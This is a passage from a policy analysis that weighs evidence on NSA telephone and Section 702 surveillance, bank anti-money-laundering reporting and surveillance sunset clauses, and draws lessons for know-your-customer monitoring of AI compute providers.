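The fullest test of a bulk programme is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member US federal agency. The programme gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of most Americans' calls, but not their content, and the NSA kept the records for five years. When analysts reasonably suspected that a number was linked to terrorism, they could look up its contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further.

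Investigators could already ask a telephone company for a single suspect's records. The NSA's database was faster and showed indirect contacts at once. It also went back further, since companies had to keep call records for only 18 months.

New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* quotes several large claims that officials made for the NSA's programmes after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013. President Obama spoke of at least 50 averted threats, and the chairman of the House intelligence committee said the programmes had stopped 54 attacks. The intelligence agencies themselves claimed less. They listed 54 events in which either the telephone records or Section 702, a separate power over foreigners' communications, had "contributed to a success story", and only 12 of those events involved the telephone records.

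The President's Review Group, appointed by Obama, reported first, in December 2013. It found that the telephone programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", a passage the Cato Institute later quoted. The group also objected to the legal standard, which let the government demand any records relevant to a terrorism investigation. It compared this to making banks hand over financial data whenever the police thought it relevant to a drug cartel investigation. It wanted a judge to approve requests about particular people instead.

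PCLOB then examined the 12 cases. Its members received classified briefings and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. For each case they asked what the records had added and whether a targeted request would have produced the same result. They let the agencies check the facts in the draft but kept control of the conclusions.

In five of the cases, the records only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In the other seven, they mostly confirmed what the FBI had found by other means. One of the seven was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which the NSA discovered by monitoring the emails of a known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later supplied a number for one of the plotters, whom the FBI had already identified.

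The programme's strongest case was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was the only previously unknown suspect whom the records arguably helped to identify, but the FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to open investigations. New America adds that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before wiretapping him, so the database's speed made little difference.

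PCLOB accepted that the programme had some value but did not think this was enough. It asked whether less intrusive means would give comparable results, and whether any unique benefit outweighed the harm to privacy. The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that three of the five members agreed with the report's conclusions. One of the two dissenters, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the programme more useful than her colleagues did and disputed the analysis of its efficacy, but she agreed that the government had failed to show that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

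New America tried to determine from public records what had started the investigations of 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since 2001, or who had died before prosecutors could charge them. The telephone records had played an identifiable part in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, or about four people. Section 702 surveillance had done so in 4.4 per cent.

These percentages are uncertain because public sources did not reveal what had started the investigation in 28 per cent of the cases. If the telephone records had started all of those investigations, their share would rise to 29 per cent. That is very unlikely, but the data cannot exclude it.

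*A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (Wittes, 2014) called the study fatally flawed. The NSA mainly watches foreigners, and its greatest successes may happen abroad and never reach an American court. The agency can also help an investigation that someone else began. Of the study's 105 incidents, 24 happened before 2006, when the law first allowed the telephone programme in its later form. These objections seriously weaken the study as evidence about the NSA's work in general. They weaken PCLOB's findings much less, because PCLOB read the secret files and counted help at every stage of a case.

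Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower one. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA received only those within two steps of a court-approved number. PCLOB reported that 14 court orders in 2018 still produced 434 million records about more than 19 million telephone numbers.

The new programme led to 15 intelligence reports, and PCLOB found in 2020 that only two of them contained information the FBI did not already have. The FBI opened an investigation based on one and took no further action on the other. The programme cost about $100 million, or $50 million for each report with new information. A compute regulator could repeat this mistake if it had to justify its interest in only one customer but could then collect the records of everyone who had shared data or accounts with that customer.

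### Reviews that found value

PCLOB was far more positive about Section 702, which lets the government collect the content of calls and emails when it reasonably believes the target is a foreigner abroad (barnoldlaw, 2014). In July 2014, PCLOB reported that more than a quarter of the NSA's terrorism reports drew on this material. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, the material first alerted the government to a plot or suspect. In 2023, PCLOB again found the power valuable, but a majority saw little evidence that the FBI's millions of searches for Americans' communications had been of much value.

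Officials defended Section 702 again in June 2026, while Congress was debating its renewal. They credited it with disrupting possible terrorist acts, giving insight into ransomware attacks and helping to kill the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri in 2022, according to AP. These examples make it hard to call the power useless, but they do not show how often it succeeds or how often another source would have been enough.

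Section 702 also provides only weak support for monitoring a whole industry, because the agencies choose each target. The closest equivalent in compute monitoring would be examining the computing jobs of a customer already under suspicion.

Britain's 2016 Bulk Powers Review gives supporters of broad collection better evidence. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, and a small team with security clearance studied about 60 cases from the intelligence agencies. ITPro's *Bulk data harvesting essential to counter terrorism, according to report* lists the four powers they reviewed as bulk interception, equipment hacking, personal datasets and communications data. Anderson found a proven operational case for three of them. He called the case for the fourth, bulk hacking, distinct but unproven because the agencies had not yet used it, and workload telemetry would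 be unlikely to get a better verdict today.

The campaign group Liberty had urged Anderson to ask in his review whether the agencies would have missed crucial information "but for" the breadth of the powers. He looked for alternatives and often found them slower, more dangerous or less effective. But his task was to judge whether the powers were useful and needed for operations. He did not decide whether their benefits justified the intrusion on privacy, so his conclusions cover only part of the human-rights test.

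The British and American findings on telephone data conflict less than they first appear to, because the agencies used the data differently. The NSA searched its database for only about 300 suspect numbers in a year, whereas MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use its store of communications data in 2015. MI5 also kept its data for one year, while the NSA kept its data for five. The usefulness of similar records can vary between countries, depending on what else investigators have. A compute regulator therefore can't rely on either result and would have to show what telemetry adds to the reports, tips and public information available in its own country.

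### What a review of secret cases can prove

Reviewers with classified access can check whether an official's account is true by looking at when each piece of information arrived and whether another agency already had it. Outsiders cannot check this, which explains how the claim of 54 stopped attacks lasted as long as it did.

The agencies usually choose which cases reviewers see, and they choose successes, so a negative finding is more persuasive than a positive one. If the 12 best examples include no disrupted attack, the other cases are unlikely to include many. But a reviewer who sees impressive examples still doesn't know how many searches produced nothing useful.

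These reviews also have no control group, because no agency investigates half its suspects without a database for comparison. Reviewers have to imagine how a case would have gone without the database, and well-informed people disagree. One of the September 11 hijackers telephoned a house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000, when the NSA was already monitoring that house. PCLOB argued that the agencies could simply have asked American telephone companies for calls to the Yemeni number. Rachel Brand, the other dissenter, thought the bulk records could have been instrumental in preventing the attacks. She cited Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had served on the review group that found the programme inessential. Morell wrote that the records would probably have prevented the attacks.

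### Measures of success for compute monitoring

PCLOB sorted the 12 cases into seven kinds of success, and a case could count under more than one. The categories adapt quite well to compute surveillance, and the right-hand column gives a possible equivalent for each.

| Kind of success | Cases out of 12 | Equivalent for compute monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out an American connection | 5 | Showing that a suspicious data centre is not training a frontier model |
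| Adding or confirming details | 7 | Confirming the size of a run that a developer has declared |
| Sorting urgent leads | 4 | Quickly finding which provider hosts a run that officials believe is dangerous |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably | Finding an unknown developer above the threshold |
| Finding that a known suspect has entered the country | 0 | Finding that a banned customer has rented chips |
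| Discovering a plot | 0 | Finding a large run whose developer has skipped required safety tests |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | Getting a developer to stop or fix a dangerous project in time |

Legislators should decide in advance which rows matter. Requiring developers to report their own runs could count as a success even if it only confirms details, because it intrudes little and aims only to keep the regulator informed. Telemetry on thousands of customers should have to find things that nobody declared. For each finding, the regulator should record whether it already had the information from another source, and how much money and staff time the search took.

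Compute regulators also have an advantage over counterterrorism agencies because they can stage the event they are looking for. A regulator could pay a trusted company to disguise a harmless training run and see whether the monitoring staff find it. Twenty such trials would give a rough detection rate, and ordinary jobs running at the same time would provide the comparison that the NSA reviews lacked. The trials would not show how many real hidden runs exist, and a hostile government might hide its runs better than the hired company.

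Little public evidence is available for applying these measures now, because the US government does not appear to have published what it learned under Executive Order 14110. PCLOB recommended publishing more detailed surveillance figures, in ranges if necessary, and explaining what they mean. A compute regulator could publish how many reports it received and how many led to questions or changes in a developer's plans. With only about 15 companies reporting, it would need to group the figures so that readers could not identify a single company's project.

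### Why most alerts could be false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose that providers report 100,000 rental jobs in a year, and 10 of them are hidden frontier training runs. The software flags 90 per cent of the hidden runs and 1 per cent of the innocent jobs.

The software flags 9 of the 10 hidden runs. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,990 innocent jobs, or about 1,000. The chance that a flagged job is a hidden run is therefore 9 in 1,009, or less than 1 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are hidden runs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is genuine is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In this example *p* is 0.01 per cent and *f* is a hundred times larger, so false alarms far outnumber genuine ones.

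The regulator could not tell from the number of alerts whether there were any hidden runs, because there would be about 1,009 alerts with 10 hidden runs and about 1,000 with none. Each alert may also lead an analyst to open a customer's history, the most intrusive stage of the scheme.

If the regulator looks only at the 500 largest jobs, and all 10 hidden runs are among them, it still finds 9. It also wrongly flags about 5 of the 490 innocent jobs, or 1 per cent, so nearly two alerts in three are genuine. To do as well while watching all 100,000 jobs, the regulator would need software with a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Narrowing the scheme therefore improves its accuracy and proportionality, and spares 99,500 jobs from examination.

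This only works if hidden runs are large. If developers had disguised five of the ten as many small jobs, the regulator would find only four or five, because it would never examine the small jobs. A government could cite that risk as a reason to monitor small jobs too, but it should first show that splitting a frontier run is practical and that its software can identify which jobs belong to the same run.

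A second check before anyone opens a customer's file would also reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were independent, about 8 genuine alerts and 10 false ones would remain. But two checks that both rely on power draw and network traffic will probably flag the same innocent jobs. Comparing flagged jobs with declared runs, or asking the provider about them, would be more independent.

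### Catastrophes that leave no case file

Supporters of monitoring can object that its greatest success would be a catastrophe that never happens, which a review of case files could not document. Officials made a similar argument to PCLOB about the telephone records programme, which they likened to a burglar alarm or fire insurance. PCLOB answered that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, on the New York subway, an airliner on Christmas Day and Times Square. Compute monitoring has no comparable record, so its critics cannot give the same answer.

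The absence of an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether monitoring works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and monitoring halves it. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 90 per cent without monitoring and 95 per cent with it.

However, the objection does not apply to detection, because a regulator that finds and stops a dangerous run will have a record of the alert, the inquiry and the developer's response. Only deterrence leaves no record, and a scheme can deter people only if they know about it. The objection is therefore stronger for a public reporting law than for the telephone programme, which was secret until 2013.

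Deterrence also leaves indirect traces. Developers might ask the regulator whether a planned run is covered, or complete safety tests earlier than before. Some customers might withdraw when a provider asks who owns them. These changes would not prove that the law prevented a disaster, but if none appeared after several years, it would be hard to believe that the law deterred anyone. An unusual number of jobs just below the threshold, however, would suggest that developers were changing how they report their work without making it safer.

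Without some test of this kind, the argument from unseen success would justify reading every prompt as easily as it justifies an annual form. Brand accepted a version of this argument and would have kept the telephone programme running until the government had an adequate alternative. But she wanted regular formal reassessments, with approval from the most senior officials and briefings to Congress. She wanted each reassessment to cover whether newer investigative tools had made the records less useful.

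## Studies of bank reporting as a precedent for cloud providers

Proposals for customer checks on compute mostly copy the rules against money laundering, which require banks to monitor their customers and report to the government. American banks have worked under such rules since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, so there is half a century of experience with making private companies monitor their customers for the state. Investigators often use the reports, but they never open most of the routine ones, and it is doubtful that the system has reduced money laundering much.

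### How banks report on their customers

1. When someone opens an account, the bank checks who they are. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.
2. The bank estimates how risky the customer is and investigates the riskier ones more closely.
3. Software compares the customer's transactions with expected patterns and raises alerts, which employees review.
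4. If a transaction still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious-activity report and must not tell the customer. It also files a currency transaction report on anyone who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it suspects anything.
5. A financial intelligence unit, which is a government office, stores and analyses the reports and shares them with investigators. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

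FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in one year. About 335,000 businesses and other filers send in reports of some kind, and staff at 464 agencies can search them.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the fullest proposal to copy this system. Its threshold would start at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers could calculate each customer's total FLOP from their billing records. They would set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks.

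The provider would keep a customer file much like the one Ansari proposes, including the home addresses, nationalities and identity numbers of owners and key staff. It would also watch for high-level changes in use, such as signs that a customer is training a model after saying it would only run one. Egan and Heim stress that this requires no access to code or data.

Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile could include firms on American blacklists, firms with strong links to a "country of concern", firms with unclear funding, and anyone requesting far more compute than the leading models of the day needed.

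Egan and Heim take two warnings from banking. Customers began to split large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and AI developers might similarly split training runs. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial penalties for deliberate breaches, and they suggest that competing cloud companies share information about customers who may be splitting their work.

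### How many reports lead anywhere

Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious-transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. This average is hard to interpret because countries count different things. Dutch companies report "unusual" transactions, and the national unit then decides which are suspicious. The unit received almost 3.5 million reports of unusual transactions in 2024, up from 2.3 million the year before, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025).

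The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4 per cent of reports brought any follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The true rate of use is probably higher, because the institute wanted lighter rules and banks cannot see when investigators read their reports in the database. One would also expect a low rate when software searches for something rare.

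Official figures look much better when they count the investigations linked to bank reports, but such a link proves little. A suspect who once deposited $11,000 in cash has a report on file even if it contained nothing useful to the investigators. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency found at least one report about the main suspect in 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened in 2025, according to FinCEN. But only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a report. For the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to reports ranged from 15.1 per cent in international terrorism to 47.6 per cent in organised drug crime.

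FinCEN also surveyed its users. Of the about 1,400 people who answered, 91 per cent said they had learned something new from the reports, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

The best study of routine reporting is *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It used FinCEN's access records to see which cash reports anyone had opened. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million reports between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal. That figure excludes intelligence agencies and most use of the copies that federal agencies keep on their own systems. GAO partly filled this gap for 2023 and found that agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the decade's reports that year, whether through the portal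 or on their own systems.

GAO blamed much of the waste on the $10,000 threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. An adjusted threshold of about $72,880 would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. A fixed FLOP threshold would have a similar problem, because falling compute prices would bring more customers above it each year.

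Under human-rights law, storing a report is an interference even if nobody reads it, so the government must justify keeping millions of files that its investigators have not opened. It has struggled to do so, partly because it did not collect the evidence. In 2020 Congress ordered the Justice Department to tell FinCEN how it used the reports, but two years later GAO found that FinCEN still received only limited data, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

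### How much crime the system stops

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, gives the harshest estimate, that authorities recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, a success rate of 0.1 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his estimate that compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred times what authorities recover.

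Pol admits that the data are poor and the findings "cannot be definitive". Nobody can count criminal money directly, and seizures are only one purpose of the system. Reports can also help to convict a fraudster who has already spent the money, or deter someone from attempting fraud. Europol later estimated, in *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023), that authorities capture less than 2 per cent of the proceeds of organised crime. By that estimate, the rate could be much higher than Pol's but would still be very low.

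El Khoury (2026), a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, reaches a similar view from long-run trends in the book review *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*. Illicit finance still seems to amount to 2 to 5 per cent of the world economy despite decades of heavy spending to combat it. Some of it has moved elsewhere. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research, co-written by the economist Alessandro Peri, on how rules in one part of the world can push laundering into another. A compute scheme run by one country could similarly send customers to less regulated clouds, as Egan and Heim acknowledge.

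Given these estimates, a government cannot prove that customer checks on compute are necessary by pointing out that banks also check their customers. However, the estimates do not show that checks on compute would fail.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how harsher penalties for missed reports can make matters worse. In his model, banks watch transactions and report suspicious ones, the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate, and a bank pays a fine if it fails to report money laundering.

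In a simplified model, a bank thinks a transaction has probability *q* of being criminal. Filing a report costs the bank *c*, and failing to report a criminal transaction costs it an expected fine of *F*. The bank saves money by reporting whenever *qF* is greater than *c*, or *q* is greater than *c*/*F*. If a report costs $100 and the expected fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 per cent chance of being criminal. If the expected fine rises to $1 million, it reports any transaction with more than a 0.01 per cent chance.

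The extra reports all concern transactions that the bank previously considered too innocent to report, so the average report becomes less informative. The government cannot easily pick out the bank's real suspicions, because the bank labels every reported transaction suspicious. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns nothing from the bank's judgement. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, which would raise *c*. He found American data consistent with the model, but the data could not rule out other explanations.

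Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action. The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, which suggests that a regulator can get more reports without simply getting worse ones. The study measured reports rather than crimes, so it cannot show whether laundering fell. An inspector can examine how carefully a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed report penalizes only the failure to file it.

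Cloud companies might over-report more than banks do, at least at first. The Egmont Group, a worldwide network of financial intelligence units, found in its *Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) that defensive or poor reports come particularly from businesses outside finance. A cloud provider that faces a large fine for missing a dangerous customer, and has no experience recognizing one, would have a strong incentive to report anyone unusual.

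### Customers whom providers would rather drop

A bank can also avoid fines by closing an account. In 2018, GAO estimated from a survey that about 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may well have been criminals, but GAO could not separate them from the rest using the survey. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profit was the main factor in such decisions, and that they heavily affected small money-transfer companies and charities working abroad. These customers cost a lot to check and bring in little revenue.

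The same calculation would protect large AI developers and harm small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a customer costs a cloud provider $5,000, and that each customer brings a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 million fine. The expected cost is $15,000 per customer. A provider with a 10 per cent profit margin before these costs would keep a customer who spends $50 million but lose money on one who spends $100,000.

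At Egan and Heim's original threshold, nearly every customer would be worth keeping. If a government lowered the threshold to 10^23 FLOP, providers might drop start-ups with anonymous investors, or resellers that cannot say who uses their chips. They might also drop research groups with ties to China, since Egan and Heim's list of possible risk factors includes a director's current post at a research institution in a country of concern. A person who had done nothing dangerous could then lose access to compute because of an employer or funder.

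Finding another cloud provider would be harder than finding another bank, because only a few companies rent out large clusters. If they shared warnings about customers, one company's mistaken rejection could lead the others to reject the same customer. A compute statute should therefore require providers to give reasons when they drop a customer, and let the customer appeal to someone who can correct the record.

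### Who may see ownership records

Customer checks depend on knowing who owns a company, and courts have limited what states can do with that information. A 2018 EU directive required every member state to give the public access to the names of companies' beneficial owners. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), two complainants challenged Luxembourg's register, one citing a risk of kidnapping and extortion. The EU Court struck down the requirement. It held that public access seriously interfered with the owners' private life and personal data, because an unlimited number of people could learn about their finances and pass the information on.

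The ruling leaves room for customer checks, since it did not stop authorities and banks from using the registers, but it would be a serious obstacle to a public list of everyone who rents large amounts of compute. The Court's reasoning on necessity may matter even more. The directive's defenders said an earlier rule, which limited access to people with a "legitimate interest", had been hard to apply because the term was difficult to define. The Court replied that this difficulty did not justify opening the register to everyone. By analogy, a government could not justify collecting every customer's file on the grounds that it cannot define a suspicious training run.

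The United States has retreated further, for different reasons. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, in a register that was never public. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all American companies, which cut the number covered from about 32.5 million to about 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). In August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information it had already collected about Americans. It cited privacy, the burden on business and other ways of learning who owns a company (Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026)).

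Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the statute and that deleting records would deprive investigators of evidence (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026)). Human-rights law would normally favour deleting records the state no longer has a reason to hold, but that argument is weaker if FinCEN had no power to drop the reporting duty.

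The exemption also weakens Egan and Heim's plan, which relied on ownership reporting to expose shell companies. A foreign buyer can now form a company in Delaware without telling FinCEN who owns it. The cloud provider can still ask who the owner is, but the regulator has no federal register to check the answer against.

### Where the comparison with banks holds

Reporting on compute would have some large advantages over reporting on money. FinCEN receives reports from hundreds of thousands of businesses, and the ten busiest filers made only about 45 per cent of suspicious-activity reports in 2024 (FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*). Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few American providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and a small number of their customers. If providers filed 200 reports a year, officials could read every one and avoid the main waste that GAO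 found in cash reporting.

Very large training jobs are also harder to hide than cash. A customer can split $50,000 into six deposits to stay under a reporting threshold, but developers are less likely to split a training job because they prefer chips that sit close together and exchange data quickly. They also usually negotiate for that much compute in advance, so the provider's sales staff know about the job before it begins.

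The small number of companies is also a disadvantage. Google trains its own models on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in developers who rent from them. A bank usually has less to lose by reporting a depositor than a cloud company would by reporting itself or a business partner. Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own chips might keep similar records, but a regulator would need inspections or some other independent check.

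The comparison is weakest when it comes to recognizing suspicious activity. Banks have decades of convictions to learn from, and they can notice when a café with ten customers a day deposits $40,000 a week. Cloud providers have no record of catastrophic training runs to teach them the warning signs. A dangerous model may take the same number of chips and weeks to train as a harmless one. The difference may lie in the training data or the developer's safety tests, which the provider cannot see without the kind of inspection that Egan and Heim want to avoid.

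Most of their high-risk profile therefore describes who the customer is, which may help to enforce export controls but does little to show whether a model is dangerous. Only the request for an unusually large amount of compute reveals much about the work itself, and a provider can measure that amount without suspecting anyone.

A compute law would do better to copy the cash report than the suspicious-activity report, with a threshold high enough that officials can read everything they receive. The provider would not have to judge whether activity is suspicious, so the threat of a fine for failing to file would not lead it to file unwarranted reports. It could also tell the customer about the report, which banks may not do when they report a suspicion. The customer could then correct an error or challenge the demand.

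## What happened to surveillance laws that had expiry dates

American banks still report cash deposits at a threshold the Treasury chose in 1972, and no deadline has ever required Congress to reconsider it. A sunset clause creates such a deadline by making a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of a surveillance power then have to find the votes to keep it, and in theory show that it works, instead of opponents having to pass a bill to end it.

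Expiry dates fit the European rule that a state must show periodically that a threat still exists. But legislatures have usually renewed expiring surveillance powers, sometimes for longer than before. The few lapses resulted mostly from political quarrels rather than evidence that a power was useless.

### Studies of counterterrorism sunsets

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunsets in American law have done the opposite of what their supporters intended. Legislators who worry about civil liberties accept a harsh law because it is temporary, and Congress then fails to correct it. Supporters expect a calmer debate once the crisis has passed, but Berman thinks they misjudge how the world will change and overlook the president's dominance of counterterrorism policy. It would be easy to misjudge the future in the same way with AI, since alarm about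 new models may well be greater in two years than it is now.

McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found only two Australian federal anti-terrorism laws with a sunset clause. One of them, passed in 2003, let the domestic intelligence agency ASIO compel people to answer questions and detain them for up to seven days. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, report that this law was first set to expire after three years, and that parliament then renewed it for ten years although a parliamentary committee had recommended five.

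In 2012, Australia's independent monitor of security laws found no scenario that required ASIO's detention power, which the agency had never used. He made nine recommendations about the questioning power, six of which would have restricted it, and parliament adopted only one of those six. In 2014, parliament extended both powers until 2018 without waiting for the next review, and ordered two more reviews. It abolished the detention power in 2020, 17 years after creating it, but widened the questioning power in the same act.

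*Do sunset clauses work* (2016), a conference paper on two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws, concluded that the laws' sunset clauses did not enable parliament to hold the government to account. De Vries and Molloy are more hopeful in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, but only where a high-quality, evidence-based review informs the decision.

None of these studies can show how the same laws would have fared without an expiry date. Lauenroth (2025) argues in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that counterterrorism law would almost certainly have become narrower over time if the 2001 and 2002 laws authorising American military force had included expiry dates. That is plausible, but as hard to prove as the opposite view.

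### From the PATRIOT Act to the 2020 lapse

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. By April 2003, Republicans led by Senator Orrin Hatch were trying to remove the expiry dates (Walker 2003, *Sunrise, Sunset*). In March 2006, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

Section 215, which the NSA used to collect telephone records in bulk, was one of the two that kept an expiry date. Congress renewed it seven times, according to Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine*, mostly while the programme was still secret. The first deadline after Snowden's leaks mattered much more. Section 215 and two related powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day the USA FREEDOM Act restored them but ended bulk collection.

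Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* credits the deadline for the reform and suggests that Congress might have left the programme intact without it. Just Security argues that reform needed both the deadline and Snowden's disclosures. The seven quiet renewals support Just Security's view and give a compute regulator another reason to publish its results.

The USA FREEDOM Act gave the NSA six months to change systems. NSA analysts then lost access to the old records, but the agency had to preserve them because of pending lawsuits. A sunset clause with no provision for stored data can therefore end a programme while leaving its database in place.

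The same three powers lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill. The NSA had already shut down the narrower telephone programme, although the administration had asked Congress to renew the power permanently. The old law let investigators keep using the expired powers, with no time limit, in any investigation that had begun before the deadline. An inquiry into a terrorist group can stay open for years, so the lapse only partly ended the powers.

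### Britain's 2014 data-retention act

In April 2014, the EU Court struck down the European law that made telephone and internet companies keep customers' data. Britain passed a replacement, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, in four days that July. Parliament set it to expire at the end of 2016 and required David Anderson, who later led the Bulk Powers Review, to review the whole field of investigatory powers before then.

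His 2015 report helped shape the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which made judges approve the most intrusive warrants. The act also let ministers order companies to keep records of the internet services their customers used. Britain had set a deadline and held a serious independent review, as advocates of sunset clauses recommend, and ended up with better safeguards on a wider power that had no expiry date.

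### The 2026 lapse of Section 702

Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, grew out of a 2007 law that Congress set to expire after 180 days. Every renewal since 2008 has set a new expiry date, and renewals have been the main occasions for amending the law (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*, 2025). The amendments have both limited and expanded the power. In 2024, Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but it also required more kinds of companies to help and added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection.

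An approaching deadline may also improve behaviour before any vote. According to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year of the last renewal, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Other pressures, including criticism from the surveillance court, could also explain the fall.

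The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. Congress then passed short extensions, the last of them to 12 June, while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant for those searches. On 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power for three years with tighter checks but no warrant requirement. It attached the renewal to an unrelated Senate bill, along with a ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. On 5 June, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the package, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*.

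Negotiators had meanwhile moved towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms (McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026)). The talks collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while he was due to oversee it. On 11 June, the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans voting against and seven Democrats in favour (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)).

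The law lapsed the next day, but collection continued. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March, and a transition clause keeps every existing order in effect until it expires. Republican Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the clause preserves this protection, and that the court upheld directives under similar wording in 2008. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

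The existing orders expire on 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a separate court order based on probable cause for each target.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not renewed the law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal before they take over. He expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant rule, told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

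Supporters hope to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. "We don't have two weeks to work just on FISA," Senator Mike Rounds explained (quoted in Locke Step, *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*). Congress used the defence bill for a short extension in 2023. A group of 27 civil-society organisations objects that members who want a warrant rule would get no separate vote on it and have to oppose the entire defence bill.

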